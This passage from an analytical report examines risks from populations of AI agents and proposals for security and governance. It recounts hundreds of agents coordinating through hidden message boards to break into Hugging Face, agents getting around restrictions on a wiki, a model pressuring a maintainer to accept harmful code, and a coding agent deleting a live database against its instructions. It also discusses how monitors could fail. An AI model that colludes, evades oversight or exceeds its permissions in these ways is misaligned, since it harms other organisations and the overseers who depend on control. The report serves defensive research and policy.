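Agreement among agents is also poor evidence of persuasion when the agents are copies of the same model. About 95% of those involved ran on one unreleased research model and nearly all the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, so many may have reached the same conclusion independently. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter post under the same title, lists learning about the grader as the most common reason for joining. Researchers could test for persuasion with Vaid's method of changing what agents can see, by showing some agents the full board and others only its technical information, then comparing how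 many join.

According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that agents deferred to one another partly because it had trained them to work under the direction of other agents. An agent trained this way might treat a stranger's message as an assignment. Developers could change that training, but agents working in teams need to follow one another's instructions to be useful.

### How the attack ended

Most of the attackers stopped for reasons that nobody has explained, and Hugging Face then shut out the rest. The dates in the table come from Wijk and colleagues and from OpenAI's technical report.

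| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note asking others for a missing file |
| 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board |
| 27 June | Staff investigate an alert and advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents crashes the software store, and OpenAI replaces it, which erases the messages |
| 8 July | Agents start a new board |
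| 11 July | Hundreds of agents join the attack on Hugging Face |
| 12 July | Many agents, including all the main coordinators, stop at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

The investigators suspect that an outside process ended the runs on 12 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know about the attack at the time, so this was apparently not a response to it. The alarm on 19 July came from a separate test. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* explains that agents in that test had found keys the attackers left behind and used them to enter one of OpenAI's own computing clusters.

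OpenAI missed several chances to act sooner, and it concedes in its report that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Accounts differ on how much it understood in early July. After a talk by the company's executives, Fortune reported in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) that OpenAI discovered the messages and shut the operation down. According to the later technical report, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet know about the message board or realise how much the communication mattered.

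Anderson argues that erasing a message board can favour the most persistent groups, since only those will rebuild. The episode fits that argument, but the agents that built the second board may instead have learned the habit in training, as OpenAI says it trained them while the first board was in use.

Anderson also predicts that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than their members, because an agent with a modest goal needs less help. This attack gives that idea little support, because the agents gained wide access to another company's systems and kept using it to try to pass their test.

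### Other incidents

Besides the message board at OpenAI, Clark describes one that OpenAI agents created on an obscure German wiki in mid-June. The agents were supposed only to read the internet, but they found a way to write on the wiki and left about 18,000 posts asking for answers, pooling results and sharing ways around their restrictions. Activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out. Outside researchers later found and published the posts, and OpenAI then acknowledged the incident and said it was working on rules for when to disclose such events.

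Secondary accounts can conflate these cases. The machine-written summary in OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, merges the wiki incident with the attack on Hugging Face, so anyone counting entries might record one event or two.

Anderson's review adds two cases involving Anthropic's models. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August that, during a security test, Mythos 5 had pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept harmful code, and that copies of the model had used public code repositories to coordinate between test runs. In the other case, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group had one copy of Claude divide a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which the group gave to other copies. People directed that campaign, so it shows how a group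 of agents can evade safeguards but not that agents would choose to. The fund lists this kind of task-splitting among the abilities it wants researchers to study.

### A million coding tasks

Incidents that make the news are unusual, so it is also useful to review agents' ordinary work. Google DeepMind built a prototype that checks records of its internal coding agents and passes suspicious ones to people. Shah and Flynn report that it has analysed a million tasks. Most of the events it flagged involved no hostile intent, and often an agent had misunderstood what the user wanted or been too eager to achieve it. The research helped the company build a live monitor that watches for problems such as accidentally deleted data.

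This finding suggests that deliberate sabotage is rare among the problems the company's monitor catches. But an eager agent can still do a great deal of damage. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also trying too hard to complete a task, but they can't be excused as having misunderstood it, because many recognised that they were breaking the rules.

The finding concerns agents working inside one company, where the monitor could read their reasoning as well as their actions. In a population of agents with different owners, some owners might tell their agents to deceive others, and no monitor could read every agent's reasoning. Reviewing tasks one at a time can also miss harm when a group of agents divides the work that causes it. Anderson cites research by Makins and colleagues in which monitoring each agent separately failed for this reason.

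### What a count of incidents can establish

A single well-documented incident can prove that something is possible. The July 2026 attack showed that agents in separate closed environments can find one another, divide up work and attack another company, which a developer might previously have assumed they would not do. It came a month after Shah had estimated that serious concern was a few months away. Incidents alone cannot show how common such behaviour is, because that also requires knowing how many agents behaved normally and how many incidents stayed private.

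Suppose one company runs ten million tasks, has 20 serious incidents and publishes two. Another runs 100,000 tasks, has two serious incidents and publishes both. The public sees two incidents at each company, even though the first had ten times as many and the second had ten times the rate per task. The more open company looks no better, and it would look worse if it also published a minor incident.

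Companies also cannot disclose agent activity they have not noticed. OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another notes for two months before the attack. Outsiders could find the posts on the German wiki because it was public, but they could not have found the board inside OpenAI.

First reports can also be badly wrong about scale. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts the investigators' figure with an earlier impression that one or two agents were responsible. Hugging Face's own first statement, quoted in Scientific American, was closer. It described thousands of actions across "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes", but the company did not know which AI model was behind them. The fund's research on identity and provenance is meant to solve the problem of telling whose agents are behind such an attack.

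The outside investigation is much better evidence than a company's own account, but OpenAI had some control over it. The company chose the dates, agreed the questions with the investigators and could remove non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues say the report marks any important removals, and they praise OpenAI for sharing over a thousand unredacted records, though most of these lacked a small part of the agent's activity. They also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about the report. One commenter on LessWrong called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access that air-accident investigators have.

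The investigators could not read all the records themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the model had lied to them but could not rule it out.

OpenAI's test also differed from ordinary use in ways that probably made trouble more likely. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and many agents had impossible tasks. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often customers' agents would behave this way.

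The test was easier to control than a public market in one respect, because a single company had deployed all the attackers. OpenAI could stop every agent, erase the messages and read the agents' reasoning afterwards, yet the attack finished before the company noticed it. If the 700 agents had belonged to 700 owners, Hugging Face could still have locked them out of its own systems, but nobody could have stopped them all or collected their records.

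Companies could make incidents easier to interpret by publishing how many tasks they monitor, how many serious problems they find and what share of planted problems their monitors catch. For example, if a monitor found 50 serious cases in a million tasks and caught half of the planted ones, a reasonable estimate would be 100 serious cases, or one in 10,000 tasks. Google DeepMind has published the number of tasks monitored for its coding agents, but not the other two figures. All three figures would still cover only one company's agents, and interactions between different companies' agents would need a separate count.

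## How risks from agent populations enter the security plan

On 18 June 2026, a week after announcing the fund, Google DeepMind published two documents on agent security. The AI Control Roadmap treats the agents Google runs internally as possible insider threats, like employees who might misuse their access, and adds safeguards in case alignment fails. *Three Layers of Agent Security*, a paper for policymakers, also covers agents that other organisations build and run.

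### From single agents to the whole ecosystem

The first layer is the individual agent, the second is multi-agent systems, and the third is the wider ecosystem, where Shah and Flynn want to strengthen cyber defenders and make society more resilient.

An accident at a company called PocketOS shows what belongs in the first layer. *From I Ask You Answer to I Say You Do* (2026), a commentary on the paper, recounts that in April 2026 a coding agent working in the company's test environment had a problem with its login details. The agent searched the files, found an access token unrelated to its task, and deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds, although its instructions forbade destructive operations.

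Established security practice could have prevented most of the damage. The agent could have done no harm with a token that lacked permission to delete anything, and backups under a separate login would have survived. The first layer mostly adapts such practices for agents: credentials that a company can revoke, permissions limited to the task, and a second AI model that checks the first one's work. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz and Olive, 2025) had already set out similar principles, under which every agent should have a human controller, limited powers, and plans and actions that people can observe.

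The third layer is meant to limit harm when other defences fail. If agents flooded a hospital's booking system, for example, staff could keep the hospital open by registering patients by hand. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a July 2026 review, argues that resilience cannot be purely technical. It warns that agents may drift from their original purpose if companies remove people to improve efficiency, and that security discussions often overlook the cost of monitoring and auditing agents.

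### Why safe agents can make an unsafe group

The second layer exists because a group of agents may be unsafe even if each agent is safe. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026), a theoretical paper from November, formalizes this problem. An agent is "safe in isolation" if it is safe on every input when it is the only agent in the system. A property is "compositional" if a group has it whenever every member has it.

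An invented example shows how safety can fail to be compositional. A travel company's agent never publishes a customer's passport number, but it shares the number with any agent that is helping with a booking. A review site's agent publishes whatever other agents send it, and has no private information of its own. Each agent is safe in isolation, but if the review site's agent helps with a booking, it will receive the customer's passport number and publish it.

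A regulator could not solve this with a list of approved agents. Two copies of the travel agent are safe together because neither publishes anything, and two copies of the review agent are safe together because neither has a secret. Approving both agents would permit the leak, but removing either one from the list would also ban a harmless pair of copies. The regulator would have to approve combinations of agents, which is impractical for a large population.

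*Pandora's Toolbox* also points out that anyone who can see a whole system at once can treat it as one bigger agent. Google can do that with its internal agents, but nobody can see a whole public market at once.

### The risks in the second layer

According to *From I Ask You Answer to I Say You Do*, Google DeepMind begins the second layer with patchwork AGI and warns that safety mechanisms designed for single agents may fail entirely when a network has abilities that none of its members has. The commentary adds that human organisations offer no precedent for this. That seems wrong, because companies routinely do things that no employee could do alone, and Tomašev and colleagues compared a patchwork AGI to a research institute for that reason.

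The second group of risks is the systemic traps that Franklin and colleagues described in March, such as a false report that sends many agents after the same resource. The commentary treats these as market stability problems, which need circuit breakers more than firewalls.

The paper also describes an accountability failure it calls the "zone of indifference". As a chain of tasks grows longer, each agent sees only its own part and carries it out normally, so the chain can cause harm without any agent malfunctioning. The phrase comes from Chester Barnard, an American executive who used it in 1938 for orders that employees will follow without question.

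Suppose a bicycle shop tells its agent to reduce storage costs. The agent asks a cloud company's agent for a list of files that nobody has opened for a year, then asks a third company's agent to delete them. The files include warranty records that the shop must keep for ten years. The list was accurate and the third agent deleted exactly what was on it, but neither of the other companies' agents had enough information about the shop to object.

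### Standards for delegation and identity

Google DeepMind's proposed remedy is a delegation protocol that settles who is accountable before the work begins. Its researchers develop the idea in a separate preprint. They argue that most agent systems treat delegation as simply splitting up a task, according to TechInformed's *Google DeepMind proposes intelligent delegation for enterprise AI agents*. They say an agent that passes on a job should also pass on limited authority, responsibility and accountability, and that the arrangement should still work when conditions change or an agent fails.

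Limiting each agent's authority does not necessarily limit their combined authority. Suppose a customer lets an agent spend $500 on a trip, and that agent gives a flight agent and a hotel agent limits of $300 each. Each limit is below $500, but together the two agents could spend $600. A protocol would have to divide the customer's authority between them, and perhaps raise the hotel limit if the flight turned out to be cheap.

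*From I Ask You Answer to I Say You Do* recommends a smaller step that developers could take now, which is to record at each handoff who assigned the job, why, and what result the receiving agent agreed to deliver. In the bicycle shop example, a condition such as "delete nothing that the law requires us to keep" would have given the third agent a reason to send the list back. But somebody has to think of the condition, and an owner who remembered the warranty records would probably have mentioned them even without such a record.

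The second layer also includes reputation systems for agents that trade repeatedly over long periods. The commentary advises developers to follow this research but not to invest in it yet, because such agents do not exist. That seems sensible for reputation systems, but identity is more urgent, as the accidental impersonation among OpenAI's agents showed a month after the paper appeared.

Google has also backed open standards for dealings between different organisations' agents. Google's *Building the safety foundations for India's agentic future* argues that trust in a connected ecosystem cannot depend on any one company's proprietary technology. One of the standards, Device Bound Session Credentials, ties a login to a particular device. If a hijacked shopping agent sent its owner's login to a thief, the thief could not use it on another device. The standard would not stop the hijacked agent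 from using the login on the owner's device to make purchases for the thief.

### Whom Google DeepMind asks to act

Shah and Flynn ask industry, policymakers and academia to agree on best practices and standards. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees* reports that the company made a more urgent appeal on X, warning of a "narrow window" to settle security protocols before multi-agent systems spread worldwide.

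The policy paper is less definite about what these groups should do in that window. According to *From I Ask You Answer to I Say You Do*, the recommendations for single agents use words like "should" and "must", while those for multi-agent systems use "could" and "may". This caution is warranted because requiring untested standards would be irresponsible, but it leaves policymakers with few rules to adopt before the deadline.

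*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* similarly finds that three proposed defences are not mature enough to use with confidence: monitors that work like antivirus software, firewalls that filter what agents send and receive, and oversight shared among several parties. The review also argues that containing an agent requires taking account of the network around it.

A government could still act on the parts that are ready, for example by requiring revocable credentials and handoff records for agents it buys, while it funds trials of reputation systems and circuit breakers. The credentials and records would be useful even if large agent economies never developed.

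Dividing the responsibility is harder. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published two weeks before Google DeepMind's paper, calls agent security a shared responsibility of developers, deployers and users. It also acknowledges that security can make agents more awkward to use. The division is fairly clear when a company buys one agent from one developer. But a job that passes through five agents could involve five developers, five deployers and five users, and each could reasonably expect another to check the result.

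### How the fund and the plan are connected

The fund and the security plan share a concern. Rohin Shah explained the fund to the press, and a week later he was one of the two authors who presented the plan. Schmidt Sciences lists *Distributional AGI Safety* among the papers that inspired the fund's call for proposals, and the plan's second layer opens with the same idea. But neither announcement mentions the other, and neither commits Google to using the grant holders' findings.

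The two also make opposite assumptions about control, since the fund excludes solutions that need a single deployer, while Google governs all its internal agents. The table compares four tasks in the two settings.

| Task | Google's internal agents | A market with many owners |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a dangerous agent | Google can stop any of them | Each owner can stop only its own |
| Trace a failure | One company holds the records | Investigators need records from every owner involved |
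| Identify an agent | Google can issue every credential | Companies must recognise one another's credentials |
| Learn from incidents | Google can apply one set of definitions | Companies need shared definitions and a reason to report |

Methods for tracing failures could carry over in either direction, because the logic of following a mistake through a chain of agents is the same whoever owns them. The difficulty is that some companies may not have kept usable records. If a job passes through the agents of five companies, and each has an 80% chance of having kept a usable record, investigators could reconstruct the whole chain only about 33% of the time. If a common standard raised each company's chance to 95%, they would succeed about 77% of the time.

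Technical work on identity, such as ways to link an agent to its owner or revoke a credential, could also carry over to a public market, but Google's authority to enforce a revocation would not. Google could block a faulty agent from all its internal systems at once, whereas a public market would depend on each site to check a list of revoked agents. A site that checked once a day might keep dealing with the faulty agent for almost 24 hours.

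Incident data would also be useful to the fund's researchers. Most of the problems flagged in Google DeepMind's million coding tasks were not hostile, so a realistic testbed should include overeager agents as well as agents that attack. The rate of problems in those tasks would not carry over to a market where agents have many owners.

Google can stop all the agents it runs, set the same permissions for all of them and access their reasoning, but it can't do any of this with agents it does not run. If Gemini Spark, the agent for which Google built its live monitor, negotiated with another company's agent, the monitor could check what Spark did and what the other agent sent, but it could not inspect the other agent's plans.

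The supervision may also be a weak point. In Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026), Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, objects that using AI to monitor AI creates another multi-agent system, in which oversight fails if the monitor protects the AI it is monitoring. The article contains no direct reply to her, though Shah told Axios that alignment is the first line of defence and that "it's always good to have multiple layers of defense". Those other layers would help only if they did not rely on the same monitor.

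The evidence that models protect one another is mixed. The AI reviewer in Vaid's study rejected almost every cheat. But the AI assistants in the Hugging Face investigation tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and a monitor that did the same could miss a problem without intending to hide it.

### The 2025 report on agent security

Much of this agenda is older than Google DeepMind's paper. A year earlier, Nichols, Nevo and Greaves (2025) published *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem*, the conclusions of a workshop held by Schmidt Sciences, the research organisation RAND and the security company Palo Alto Networks. They thanked Song, among other experts.

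They organised the subject by what needs protection: agents, the information and goals that users entrust to them, and systems that malicious agents might attack. Multi-agent problems therefore appear throughout the report instead of in their own layer. For example, trust between agents comes under the first heading and detecting collusion comes under the third. Google DeepMind's separate layer for these problems makes it easier to see which ones remain after a company has secured each of its agents.

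Nichols and colleagues make more specific engineering proposals. One is a parts list for each agent, covering its model, memory, training data and other components. If researchers found a flaw in one version of a model, owners could look up which agents use that version. Keeping the lists accurate would take work, because the parts change separately. An agent with four components, each available in five versions, could exist in 625 combinations. Nichols and colleagues also suggest that a compromised agent should fall back to a known safe state, and that "hunter" agents could look for malicious ones.

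They list several assumptions of current security that agents are likely to break. One is that central control will be enough. They expect control to become decentralised, and the fund's researchers will have to work with decentralised control too.

Another assumption is that logs are reliable. An agent's log may not match what it did, or somebody may alter the log before anyone checks it. This is a serious problem for delegation protocols, which depend on records. The bicycle shop's agent, for example, could claim that it had told the third agent to spare the warranty records. If both agents had to sign the terms of each handoff, and a third party stored a copy, neither could later change its account of them. The signatures would show what the agents had agreed to, but not whether either had kept to it.

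Nichols and colleagues also stress the need for a standard testing environment, which is the fund's highest priority. Schmidt Sciences took part in both projects, so the report may have influenced the fund, but it is not among the three papers that the funders say inspired their call.

### The governance memo of September 2026

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* of 2 September 2026 introduces proposals that assume no single owner. They came from a workshop of 40 experts that the foundation held in Paris with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Joel Leibo, who co-wrote *Virtual Agent Economies* with Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, contributed to the memo.

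The memo recommends action in five areas.

- **Identify.** Give agents standard IDs and keep registries of models, so that investigators can tell who is responsible for an agent.
- **Evaluate.** Test how agents behave with other systems, including whether they collude or give in to manipulation.
- **Monitor.** Watch continuously, with automatic containment that works as fast as the agents do.
- **Report.** Share information about incidents before they grow into wider failures.
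- **Incentivise.** Use liability, insurance and purchasing rules to reward responsible behaviour.

The last area addresses a gap in the technical plans. Google can order its own staff to keep good records, but a small company that sells agents may need a financial reason to do so. Suppose good records cost the company $20,000 a year, and an insurer charges $50,000 a year for coverage without them and $25,000 with them. Keeping the records saves the company $5,000 a year overall, even if it has no interest in safety research. To set these prices, an insurer would need to know how often agents cause losses, so this remedy depends on incident reporting.

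Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* proposes similar IDs, registries and central reporting, and argues that agents should be as easy to find as ships, whose tracking signals can show their owner, speed and past routes. But people may have good reasons to keep an agent's business private. For example, a shopping agent that told every shop its owner and its goal would have a weak bargaining position. A registry that only investigators could search would avoid this, but it would be less useful to a shop deciding whether to trust an unfamiliar agent.

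Identity and liability also work best when somebody is at fault. In the market where Anna's and Boris's agents drove up the price of a bicycle, the price would have risen even if every agent had carried a perfect ID. An investigator would have identified the three owners but found none of them at fault. Automatic containment could have stopped the rise, but somebody would have to set the threshold and have the authority to halt other people's agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet*, which announces a seminar on the memo, lists who is best placed to carry out the five actions as one of the questions still to discuss.
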